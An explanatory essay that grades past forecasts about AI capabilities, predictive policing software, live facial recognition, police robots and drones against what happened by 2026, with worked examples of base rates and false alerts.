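A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it together with the company's AI model Claude, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no explanatory paper. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the Navier-Stokes proof better fits a question about AI solving a problem by itself.

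LEAP's question was looser, because it also counted AI that gave substantial help. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance at 60% by 2040, and Aigazine gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. This result alone doesn't show that the experts were wrong, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open mathematics problems by October, which makes their forecasts look worse.

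Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

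### A survey of enthusiasts

Respondents to one survey did much better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey about the coming year from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. The respondents were unusually optimistic, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI later published the results. The last column of the table gives the pace of progress.

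| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
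| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the respondents expected too much progress. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score to 71.7%. Progress from that score was only about 0.6 times as fast as forecast. But the forecast of 88% was demanding. The many models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve about as many as all of them combined.

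On Cybench, some respondents expected high scores to attract scrutiny and thought companies would avoid reporting them. For the revenue forecast, the survey gave an outdated starting figure; the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

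These enthusiasts expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Several months later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026. But optimistic forecasts can be too early, even about capabilities. The AI Futures Project put actual progress in July 2026 at about 75% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario.

### What company leaders said

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that such a system could work alone on a task for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025 by the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the forecast a 6% chance of coming true. It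 proposes that the forecast will have clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI plainly can't do any of three things: run AI research with almost no human help, do the same for remote scientific work in most fields, or automate the vast majority of remote office jobs.

The deadline hasn't passed, and AI has already proved unsolved theorems, one of the essay's examples. But progress is well behind the schedule that Redwood Research thought the forecast implied. On that schedule, by September 2026 AI would usually complete engineering tasks inside the company that take a person many months. In November the best models could complete tasks on METR's tests that take a person about a week. The sceptical forecast, which Redwood Research made by extending METR's trend, was too slow. It put the 80% time horizon at three hours at the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April.

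Amodei also said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify whose code. Redwood Research judged that the 90% forecast had not come true, but called the situation complicated because AI was probably already writing most of the code at Anthropic. The forecast is more about deployment than capability, and it isn't much of a guide to AI's effects, since Anthropic's employees put the speed-up from AI at only 20% to 40% at the time.

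*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had reached a verdict on five by September 2026. It marked four as missed, all because they were too early: Amodei's on code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and an older one that radiologists would be obsolete. The one it marked as correct was for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Five cases chosen for their prominence are weak evidence, but three of the four misses were about AI in practical use, while the correct forecast was about a test.

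Todd judges the leaders less harshly. He found that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well, which means progress at between 1 and about 0.33 times the forecast pace. For Amodei's claim about code, that gives a date between September 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI looked about two years ahead, so the same range would put it between early 2027 and early 2031. But Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts, so it may not work over several years.

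### Sorting the State of AI Report's misses

The State of AI Report's graded predictions seem to contradict this. Its *AI predictions for 2027* lists all 69 with a reason for each grade. In 22 of the 23 misses, the predicted event had not happened by the deadline. The only miss in the other direction was a 2024 prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

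The lopsided count comes mostly from how the predictions are worded. Nearly all of them say that something will happen within twelve months. Such a prediction is still a hit if the event happens in the second month or on ten times the expected scale, so it can miss only by being too early. About six of the 69 predict that something will stall, shrink or stay much the same, and only these could fail because change came faster than predicted.

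Some of the predictions counted as hits were large underestimates. In 2022 the report predicted that a big technology company would invest more than $1 billion in an AI developer, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The report also predicted that year that audio tools would attract over 100,000 developers, and two companies each claimed more than a million users. A tally of hits and misses counts these underestimates as hits, so it can't settle whether the forecasts tend to predict too much or too little.

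Many of the 22 early predictions were also about company deals, share prices or governments. The State of AI Report found that its research predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 63%, counting partly correct predictions as half, while its geopolitics and investment predictions each scored 38%. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022.

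### Do benchmarks flatter AI?

Many of the forecasts that proved too low were about benchmark scores, and benchmarks may make AI look better than it is. A forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was still too low, whatever FrontierMath measures, but if the benchmark does flatter AI, that affects how much the error matters outside the test.

Naam makes the fullest case, comparing test-based time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that the gap between tests and real work is growing. By his reconstruction, the best test-based 80% time horizon on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, which would be about 12 minutes. Critics have suggested to him that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, or that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

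One reply to the objection is that customers, who don't pay for benchmark scores, have spent far more on AI than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected. Use at work also slightly exceeded forecasts. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But a company can pay for a tool that it is still testing or that needs constant checking, so revenue is only a rough measure of how much work AI finishes.

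The solutions to open mathematics problems are evidence against a different worry, that AI does well on tests because its training data included similar questions and answers. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. But mathematics is much less messy than most work, because Lean can automatically check a proof of any length. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can solve new problems, but weak evidence of how well it can do jobs where nobody can quickly tell whether the work is right. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

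## Has software that predicts crime arrived on schedule?

Forecasts of AI capabilities since 2020 have mostly given dates that were too late, but predictive policing has a different record. Police forces first tried the software around 2011, and dozens of cities had it a few years later. Several of the best-known users then gave it up, and nobody has shown that it lowered crime across a whole city.

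### Forecasts from the 1980s

Well before anyone sold software that predicts crime, *Delphi Forecast of the Future of Law Enforcement* (Tafoya, 1986) surveyed experts on the future of policing. William Tafoya, who worked for the FBI, used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. The answers are anonymous, so nobody has to defer to a senior colleague or defend an earlier opinion. Tafoya chose eight scholars and seven police experts from 300 names gathered in a 1984 telephone survey. They listed the important topics in the first of four postal rounds, then answered 25 questions with fixed options in the other three and reached a consensus on 17.

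The panel expected computer crime to threaten the American economy and national security by 1990. That looks right, since in November 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. But the panel didn't specify how serious the threat had to be, so the forecast could hardly have been wrong. The panel also expected massive civil disorder by 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Police Chiefs Warned of Crimes of the Future*, Tafoya told California's police chiefs in 1989 that this disorder would "eclipse" the unrest of the 1960s. Riots in Los Angeles in 1992 killed more than 60 people, more than any single riot of the 1960s. However, the 1960s riots had spread to well over a hundred cities, and no unrest on that scale had occurred again by 1999.

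Neither forecast is about AI, but Tafoya did make one about AI in an interview printed by Hansen (1987) in *Police Executives Managing with Computers*. He expected police managers to describe almost any problem to a computer and get back a list of options, such as which officer to assign to a beat with a lot of racial tension. A manager can do roughly this with a chatbot today, but Tafoya gave no date, so we can't say whether it came early or late. He also passed on an estimate that about 90% of the police agencies with any computing at the time used it as little more than an electronic filing cabinet.

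A few years later, Mooney looked at how far expert systems might help ordinary officers by 2000 in *Planning for the Use of Expert Systems to Aid Police Officers* (1991). Five American police departments had already experimented with them. The FBI was building one that drew psychological profiles of sex offenders, and it was correct about half the time, the same as the human expert. Mooney offered scenarios instead of a firm prediction, but he expected shortages of money to slow development and allowed four to eight years for a single department to make the change. Expert systems did not become routine equipment for patrol officers by 2000, so his caution was justified. Tafoya, who described the police as "about as flexible as granite" when it came to change, also had reason to be cautious (FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin, 1990).

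### Forecasts for 2017, 2025 and 2030

The clearest deployment forecast came from the police. In 2012 the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders, published a survey of nearly 200 American agencies. About 70% planned to start using predictive policing, or to use more of it, within two to five years. In 2016 the research group Upturn found that at least 20 of the 50 largest American forces (40%) had used it and another 11 were looking into it. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and some of the 70% were existing users. But large forces usually adopt such tools first, and 40% is well below what the survey would suggest.

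Also in 2016, seventeen researchers, including Rodney Brooks, wrote a report on AI in 2030 for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project based at Stanford University. Its chapter on policing, *Public Safety and Security*, forecast that by 2030 "the typical North American city will rely heavily" on AI for public safety, including predictive policing, drones, and cameras that detect unusual events. Four years remain, and nobody can grade the forecast without deciding what "rely heavily" means. One possible rule is that more than half of the cities with over 100,000 people use at least two of the three technologies every day. Under that rule, cameras and drones could still make the forecast come true, but predictive policing looks less likely to help than it did in 2016. The chapter's remark that "gaining public trust is crucial" has held up better than its optimism about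 how widely cities would use the software.

After a workshop with 23 invited stakeholders in late 2018, European researchers wrote a scenario in which many of Europe's police forces were adopting predictive policing in 2025 because their budgets had shrunk. In the scenario, the software's false alarms became rarer each year, and American cities were moving even faster, helped by new funding soon after the 2020 election. In reality, Los Angeles dropped its best-known crime-prediction software in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. The scenario described one plausible future without giving it a probability, so it would be unfair to grade it as a forecast. It was more accurate about the obstacles, which included strict European rules and a shortage of analysts. In it, people also argued over whether a fall in reported burglary meant less burglary or only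 that fewer victims were reporting it.

### How the software chooses a street

In the 1990s the New York police began using a system called CompStat to track crime with maps and statistics and to question commanders about it. Popular Science's *The Santa Cruz Experiment* (2011) presents predictive policing as the next step, from mapping past crimes to forecasting when and where the next ones are most likely.

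The best-known product, PredPol, divided the map into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) across and ranked them by risk for each shift. Some boxes are always at high risk, perhaps because they contain a large car park. Risk also rises for a while after a crime. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Policing* explains that one burglary makes another more likely soon afterwards in the same neighbourhood, or even the same house. Burglars may return because they know the way in and what they left behind.

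Seismologists had already worked out how to model events that set off more events nearby, because earthquakes have aftershocks. The crime version of their model gives each box an expected number of burglaries per day:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over its past burglaries, which happened at times tᵢ. Each burglary leads to θ more on average, and ω sets how fast the extra risk fades.

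In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.003 burglaries a day, about one a year. θ is 0.1, so one burglary in ten leads to another, and ω is 0.1 per day. Just after a burglary, the rate jumps by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to 0.013 a day, more than four times the background rate. It falls to about 0.007 after ten days and 0.0035 after thirty, almost back to normal. The software does this calculation for every box and flags the ones with the highest rates.

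According to Smithsonian Magazine, officers were usually told to spend time in a flagged box whenever they weren't answering calls, preferably at least 15 minutes in every two hours. The aim was mainly to deter burglars by being visible.

### Five times better than chance

Even in the first hours after a burglary, the box in the invented example has only about a 1.3% chance of another burglary that day. The software's accuracy is hard to describe fairly because burglary is rare in any particular small place.

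Suppose that a city has 1,000 boxes and one burglary per eight-hour shift, and that the police can watch 20 boxes. Twenty boxes chosen at random would contain 2% of the burglaries. If the software's 20 boxes contain 10% of them, it is five times better than chance. But each of those boxes has, on average, only a 0.5% chance of a burglary in that shift (10% divided by 20). A vendor's claim that the software is five times better than chance and a critic's claim that 99.5% of its predictions were wrong would therefore both be true.

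| How the police choose 20 boxes | Share of burglaries inside them | Compared with chance | Chance of a burglary in each flagged box |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2% | 1 times | 0.1% |
| From a map of last year's burglaries | 7% | 3.5 times | 0.35% |
| With the software | 10% | 5 times | 0.5% |
| With software twice as good | 20% | 10 times | 1% |

The figure for last year's map is also invented, but any fair test should include a similar comparison. No police force chooses its patrols at random, so the software's contribution in this example is the increase from 7% to 10%.

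Fifteen minutes in every two hours is an eighth of the time, so covering 20 boxes takes all the working time of two and a half officers. One of them would be in the right box at the moment of a burglary about once in 80 shifts, or once a month, so these patrols are unlikely to lead to many arrests.

Deterrence is more promising, but its effect is limited. If the patrols prevented every burglary in the flagged boxes, the city's total would fall by 10%. If they prevented half, and no burglars moved a few streets away, it would fall by 5%, or about 55 of the city's roughly 1,095 burglaries a year. By chance alone, the difference between one year and the next has a standard deviation of about 47. The software could therefore work as hoped without the chief being able to see its effect in the annual figures. A chief who bought useless software might also see burglary fall by 5% and recommend the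 software to colleagues.

### Trials on real streets

Santa Cruz began using the software in July 2011. Burglaries soon fell by 27%, although The Week's *Santa Cruz's Minority Report-like experiment* warned that this might be a coincidence. Over the first six months, burglary and property theft together were 15% lower than a year earlier, according to Communications of the ACM (2012). The police department had not added officers or changed its beats, but it said it was too early to judge the software. There was no comparison with a similar area that didn't use the software, so the fall is weak evidence that the software reduced crime.

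Machine Learning Times reported that dozens of cities were using PredPol, including Atlanta for robbery and Seattle for gun violence.

The strongest evidence in its favour is from Los Angeles. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the earthquake-style model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two in Kent, England. They compared it with crime analysts who drew up their own lists of boxes using maps and intelligence, which is a much harder test than comparing it with chance. The model's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes.

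In Los Angeles the researchers also measured the effect on crime. Each day they randomly gave officers either the model's boxes or the analysts', and the officers did not know which they had. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations, patrols following the model led to 7.4% less burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles per 1,000 minutes of patrol.

The baseline for the 7.4% is less clear. CrimeSolutions treats it as the gain over the analysts' patrols. The paper describes it as the reduction from patrolling the model's boxes, and adds that patrols in the analysts' boxes had no statistically significant effect. Those patrols may still have prevented some crime, and members of the team later said the model doubled the amount prevented. If so, its advantage over the analysts would be nearer 4% than 7%.

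George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, two of the paper's authors, had co-founded PredPol, so they stood to gain from a good result. But random assignment makes it harder for a hopeful researcher to bias the result, and the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the study as "very rigorous" in *Micro Places*. The trial is decent evidence of a modest effect in places where officers carry out the patrols. An independent team would need to repeat it before anyone could rely heavily on the exact figure.

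RAND, a research institute with no stake in PredPol, reported a less encouraging result in 2014. It evaluated a seven-month trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where police used a different model to direct their work against property crime. Three districts used the predictions, and three similar ones relied on ordinary crime maps. RAND found no statistically significant difference in property crime. It couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong, the trial was too small, or the commanders hadn't done enough with the predictions. Some of the planning meetings meant to turn the predictions into action never took place.

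An experiment in Philadelphia randomly assigned police districts to marked cars, unmarked cars, a briefing about the areas the software flagged, or no change. Where marked cars patrolled, property crime in the flagged areas was 31% lower than expected during the shift and 40% lower in the following eight hours. These are large effects, but so few crimes happened in such small areas that the reductions could have been due to chance. The researchers also thought the reductions were probably too small to change the total for a district, let alone the city.

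The worst figures are from Plainfield, New Jersey. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software had made for the city's police in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent.

The Markup's low figure doesn't by itself show that the Plainfield software was bad, because the invented software in the table has almost the same success rate and is five times better than chance. To judge the Plainfield software, we would need to know how often a box chosen by an analyst, or at random, would have matched a crime. The figure is still useful to a police chief, because it means that officers would have to follow well over 200 predictions to be near one crime. Patrols can make correct predictions look wrong by preventing the predicted crimes, but that doesn't explain the low rate here, because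 a Plainfield police captain said that the department had hardly used the software.

### A list of people in Chicago

Other software ranks people. In 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 residents whom an algorithm had identified as most likely to be involved in a shooting, partly because they had been arrested with people who were later shot. Commanders received the names with little guidance on what to do about them.

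In 2016, RAND published a comparison of the people on the list with similar people who weren't. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were more likely to be arrested for one, and the researchers suspected that detectives had been using the list to find suspects. Only three of the 405 people killed in the city in the year after the list was drawn up were on it.

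Chicago had about 2.7 million residents, so someone on the list was nearly 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident. The algorithm had found people in real danger, but it had missed 99% of the victims, and more than 99% of the people it named were not killed. These false alarms would have done little harm if the city had offered those 426 people help, but a false alarm can seriously harm an innocent person when police treat the people on a list as suspects.

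### Why police forces gave it up

Chicago's program is the clearest case of technical failure. The police later extended the scoring to almost 400,000 people, which made it close to useless for deciding whom to visit, and ended it in November 2019. The city's inspector general then reported that RAND had found the scores unreliable, that officers had too little training, and that an arrest could raise someone's score even if it never led to a conviction. The federal grant that paid for the work was also running out.

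Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018, after paying about £100,000 a year for five years. The force was satisfied with the predictions, but a senior officer said it was harder to show that they had reduced crime.

Los Angeles, which had produced the best evidence for the software, dropped it in April 2020. The police chief cited the budget, because the pandemic had cut the city's income. But local campaigners had been attacking the programme for years, and in 2019 the department's inspector general could not tell from its data whether the software reduced crime. Cost and evidence are hard to separate here, because a chief who was sure that the software prevented 7% of burglaries would probably have found the money.

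Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The city's own experiment had made the method famous nine years earlier. The city council's objection was mainly about race.

The argument behind this objection is that police records depend on where police patrol. Suppose that two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, and that police detect 10% of them in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and 2% in the other. Their records will show ten offences in the first and two in the second. Software trained on those records will rank the first as five times as risky and send more patrols there, and the patrols will find more offences. Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this in 2016 by running PredPol's published algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have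 directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

The problem should be smaller for burglary, because victims usually report it whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the Los Angeles trial, the share of arrested people who belonged to ethnic minorities did not differ significantly between the model's days and the analysts' days. The analysts worked from the same city's crime records, though, so this shows only that the model was no worse than they were. But police in Kent used the software to predict drug crimes, according to Machine Learning Times.

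PredPol, the best-known brand of crime-prediction software, renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Its engineers and some of its customers went to SoundThinking, which is better known for microphones that detect gunshots but already sold its own software for directing patrols. So this kind of product stayed on the market after the company closed.

The European Union's AI Act is the only law that bans a form of crime prediction across many countries. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that ranks places or helps a human assess someone already linked to a crime by verifiable facts. A system like Chicago's might be illegal in the EU, depending on what went into its scores and how much of the decision a human made, but PredPol's maps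 would probably be legal.

### Where it stands in 2026

Whether predictive policing has arrived depends mostly on how broadly one defines it. In 2025, Amnesty International UK counted 32 police forces in the United Kingdom that had used some kind of geographic crime prediction or profiling, and 11 that had used it on individuals. Those 32 are about three-quarters of the country's forces, far above the threshold of half used for the imaginary burglary company. But the count includes fairly simple hot-spot mapping and past projects. Counting only software that recalculates the risk of every street for every shift would give a much lower number.

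In August 2025 the UK government announced a map of England and Wales that would use data from the police, councils and social services to predict where crime was likely to happen. It committed £4 million to a first phase, asked for prototypes by April 2026 and set 2030 as the date for the full map to be in operation. The government presented the map as part of its plan to halve knife crime within a decade.

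The announcement combines three forecasts, as the burglary company's slides did. The prototype date is a capability forecast, which research teams can meet without any officer changing a patrol. The 2030 date is a deployment forecast that depends on 43 separate police forces, many with their own record systems, and on councils that have to agree to share sensitive data. Halving knife crime is an effect forecast, and the map is one of several policies aimed at it. If knife crime falls, the government can show what the map contributed only if forces start using it at different times, preferably in a random order.

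## Have facial recognition, police robots and automatic police reports arrived on schedule?

Live facial recognition did badly in its first British trials, but several forces now use it regularly, which is roughly the opposite of what happened with predictive policing. Patrol robots are far behind the boldest forecast, although drones are spreading fast. Software that drafts police reports went on sale less than eighteen months after ChatGPT came out, but independent trials haven't found the time savings its maker advertised.

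### Facial recognition's first trials

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs on a police watchlist. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how closely it resembles each photograph. If a score is above a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 machine intelligence would routinely monitor public and private spaces to prevent violence. This is a deployment forecast, but it doesn't specify a country or how much monitoring would count as routine.

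London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. South Wales Police used it in Cardiff in June 2017, when the city hosted the Champions League football final. The system raised 2,470 alerts, and 2,297 of them were wrong. The force blamed poor photographs from other agencies.

Researchers at the University of Essex watched six of the Met's trials in 2018 and 2019 and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. The Met preferred a different measure and said only about one face in 1,000 set off a false alert. As with the burglary software, both descriptions can be true, because very few of the people who walk past a camera are on the list.

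### What a tenfold improvement does

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the software identifies 80% of those 20. It raises 16 correct alerts. The number of false alerts depends on how often it mistakes somebody else for a person on the list.

| False alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts in this crowd | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
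| One per 1,000 faces | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| One per 10,000 faces | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| One per 300,000 faces | 16 | 0.3 | 98% |

If the software gives one false alert per 1,000 faces, officers who act on every alert stop about six people by mistake for each wanted person. They would soon learn to ignore the alerts. At one false alert per 10,000 faces, most of their stops are correct, even though the software catches no more wanted people. A police chief who had good reasons to reject the first system might want to buy the second.

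The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best facial recognition programs failed in 4% of searches of a photograph database in 2014, but only 0.2% in 2018. Software can improve that much within a few years without a new law or extra officers. No comparable improvement was within reach for predictive policing, because even software twice as good would rarely flag the right box for a given shift.

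In 2023 the UK's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the system that the Met and South Wales Police used. At the recommended setting, the system caught 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. It raised one false alert per 6,000 faces with a list of 10,000 people, and one per 60,000 with a list of 1,000. At those rates, about 52% of the alerts in the crowd of 100,000 would be correct with the longer list, and about 91% with the shorter one. At looser settings, the laboratory found that black people were more likely than others to set off a false alert.

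Police use of facial recognition faced legal obstacles as well as problems with accuracy. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force also hadn't done enough to check the software for bias. Better software alone would not have satisfied the court, so the force had to change its policies before it could resume.

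### Live facial recognition in 2026

The Metropolitan Police has used live facial recognition operationally since 2020. A police release reported 540 arrests in most of 2024. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. For 2025, SE Londoner reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million scanned faces.

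In that year the system raised ten false alerts from more than three million faces, or about one per 300,000, the rate used in the last row of the table. The share of wanted people that the cameras catch is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many walked past without setting off an alert.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if a quarter of the passers-by were black and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about once in 2,400 times. The Met may have used a different baseline. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because the people such software confuses usually look alike. A list with many black men could therefore produce more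 false alerts for black men, which would help explain the imbalance but not make it any fairer.

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tried facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts in Croydon, south London, instead of mounted on its usual vans. The cameras scanned 470,000 people and raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of use. It also reports the Met's claim that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from a year earlier.

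The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weak evidence that they prevent offences. At one every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests imply about 101 hours of use in six months, or roughly four hours a week. Those arrests may have prevented some crime, but it would be surprising if they prevented a tenth of the area's total. The Met also chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, and crime often falls anyway in places chosen when it is unusually high. A similar area without cameras would have made a useful comparison.

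The technology has spread well beyond London. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all of them correct by the force's account. Norwich first used the technology in November 2026, and Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the cameras scanned over 7,000 people without a match. This doesn't show that the cameras failed, because at the rates in the table, a crowd of 7,000 would produce about one correct alert on average, and no alerts about a third of the time.

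The Met now plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho, and Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) gives December 2026 as the date for the permanent ones on Oxford Street. The Met has also announced a six-month trial in which 100 officers can photograph suspects on a phone without their consent and search a million custody images for a match, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). A close-up photograph is easier to match than a face in a crowd, but a million images give the software many more chances to pick the wrong person, so the phones may not have the vans' low false-alert rate.

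### Should the law have come first?

Akiko Hart, director of the civil-liberties group Liberty, wants the Met to pause until the government has passed the dedicated facial recognition law it promised, according to Foot (2026) in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*. Another group, Big Brother Watch, also wants Parliament to act first. It points to racial bias and to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). Most Londoners also have concerns, including about errors, bias and privacy, according to polling reported by Jaffer (2026) in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*.

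The Met replies that the cameras find people wanted for serious crimes, that it deletes the image of anyone who doesn't match, and that none of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". The force also won a court case over whether its use of the technology is lawful (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*).

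Liberty's objection applies even to a camera that never made a mistake, because it would still check everyone who passed. People can reasonably disagree about whether the police should have that power. Unlike Britain, European Union countries are covered by the AI Act, which bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Two cities that own the same software could therefore deploy it at very different times.

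Kurzweil's forecast was too early for Britain. Police there were still running trials in 2019, and in 2025 the Met scanned only about one face for every two or three Londoners. Police also mostly used the technology to look for people already wanted by them or the courts, whereas Kurzweil expected machines to watch for violence. A grader who looked at China, where police in many cities were already matching faces by 2019, could grade the forecast more favourably. If machine monitoring becomes routine in London in 2027, what Kurzweil expected to take 20 years will have taken 28, or about 0.7 times the pace he forecast.

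### Face matching on body cameras

In 2019 an ethics board set up by Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, advised against adding face matching to them. The board thought the software wasn't reliable enough and worried that it worked less well for some ethnic groups than others. Axon agreed to leave it out.

Six years later, in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of face matching on Axon cameras. The trial involved up to 50 officers and a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Staff reviewed the matches afterwards, and the cameras did not alert officers in the street. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, objected that there had been too little public debate, testing and outside review. Axon described the trial as early field research, not a product launch.

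The board's advice was about 2019 software, so it doesn't rule out using better software. But a body camera moves, often films in poor light and goes wherever the officer goes, including into people's homes. The Met's results with fixed cameras don't show that face matching would work as well on body cameras, and they don't measure whether people would accept it there.

### Robots on the ground

In 2017 Dubai's police introduced a robot officer on wheels and said that robots would make up a quarter of the force by 2030. The robot had a touchscreen on its chest for reporting crimes and paying traffic fines, services that a kiosk could also provide.

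A force with 15,000 human officers would need 5,000 robots to meet such a target. Dubai has four years left and has shown only small numbers of robots in public, so it will probably miss the date by a long way. It might still claim success by counting drones, self-driving patrol vehicles and self-service kiosks, because the original forecast didn't define "robot".

New York tried a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in September 2023. The Knightscope K5, a wheeled machine about as tall as an adult, recorded video from midnight to 6 a.m. The city leased it for about $9 an hour, much less than an officer's wage, but an officer had to accompany it. It couldn't use the station's stairs, the sort of problem Donald Michie had described fifty years earlier. The city withdrew it within five months.

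### Drones

Drones have done better, partly because they can fly over obstacles and partly because a person usually controls them. In "drone as first responder" programs, an operator launches a drone from a rooftop when someone makes an emergency call. The drone often arrives before a patrol car and sends back live video. If the video shows that a reported fight is a false alarm, police don't need to send an officer.

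In 2018, Chula Vista, California, started the first police programme to send drones to emergency calls. American police forces long needed slow individual approvals to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight, but the federal regulator began granting them much faster in 2025. In Normal, Illinois, police were testing drones on selected emergency calls in October 2026, according to Crow's Nest. The criminologist Ian Adams, in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), estimates that more than 70% of American police agencies are at some stage of experimenting with drones. The figure comes from early research and includes uses other than answering emergency calls, so it doesn't mean that 70% use drones every day.

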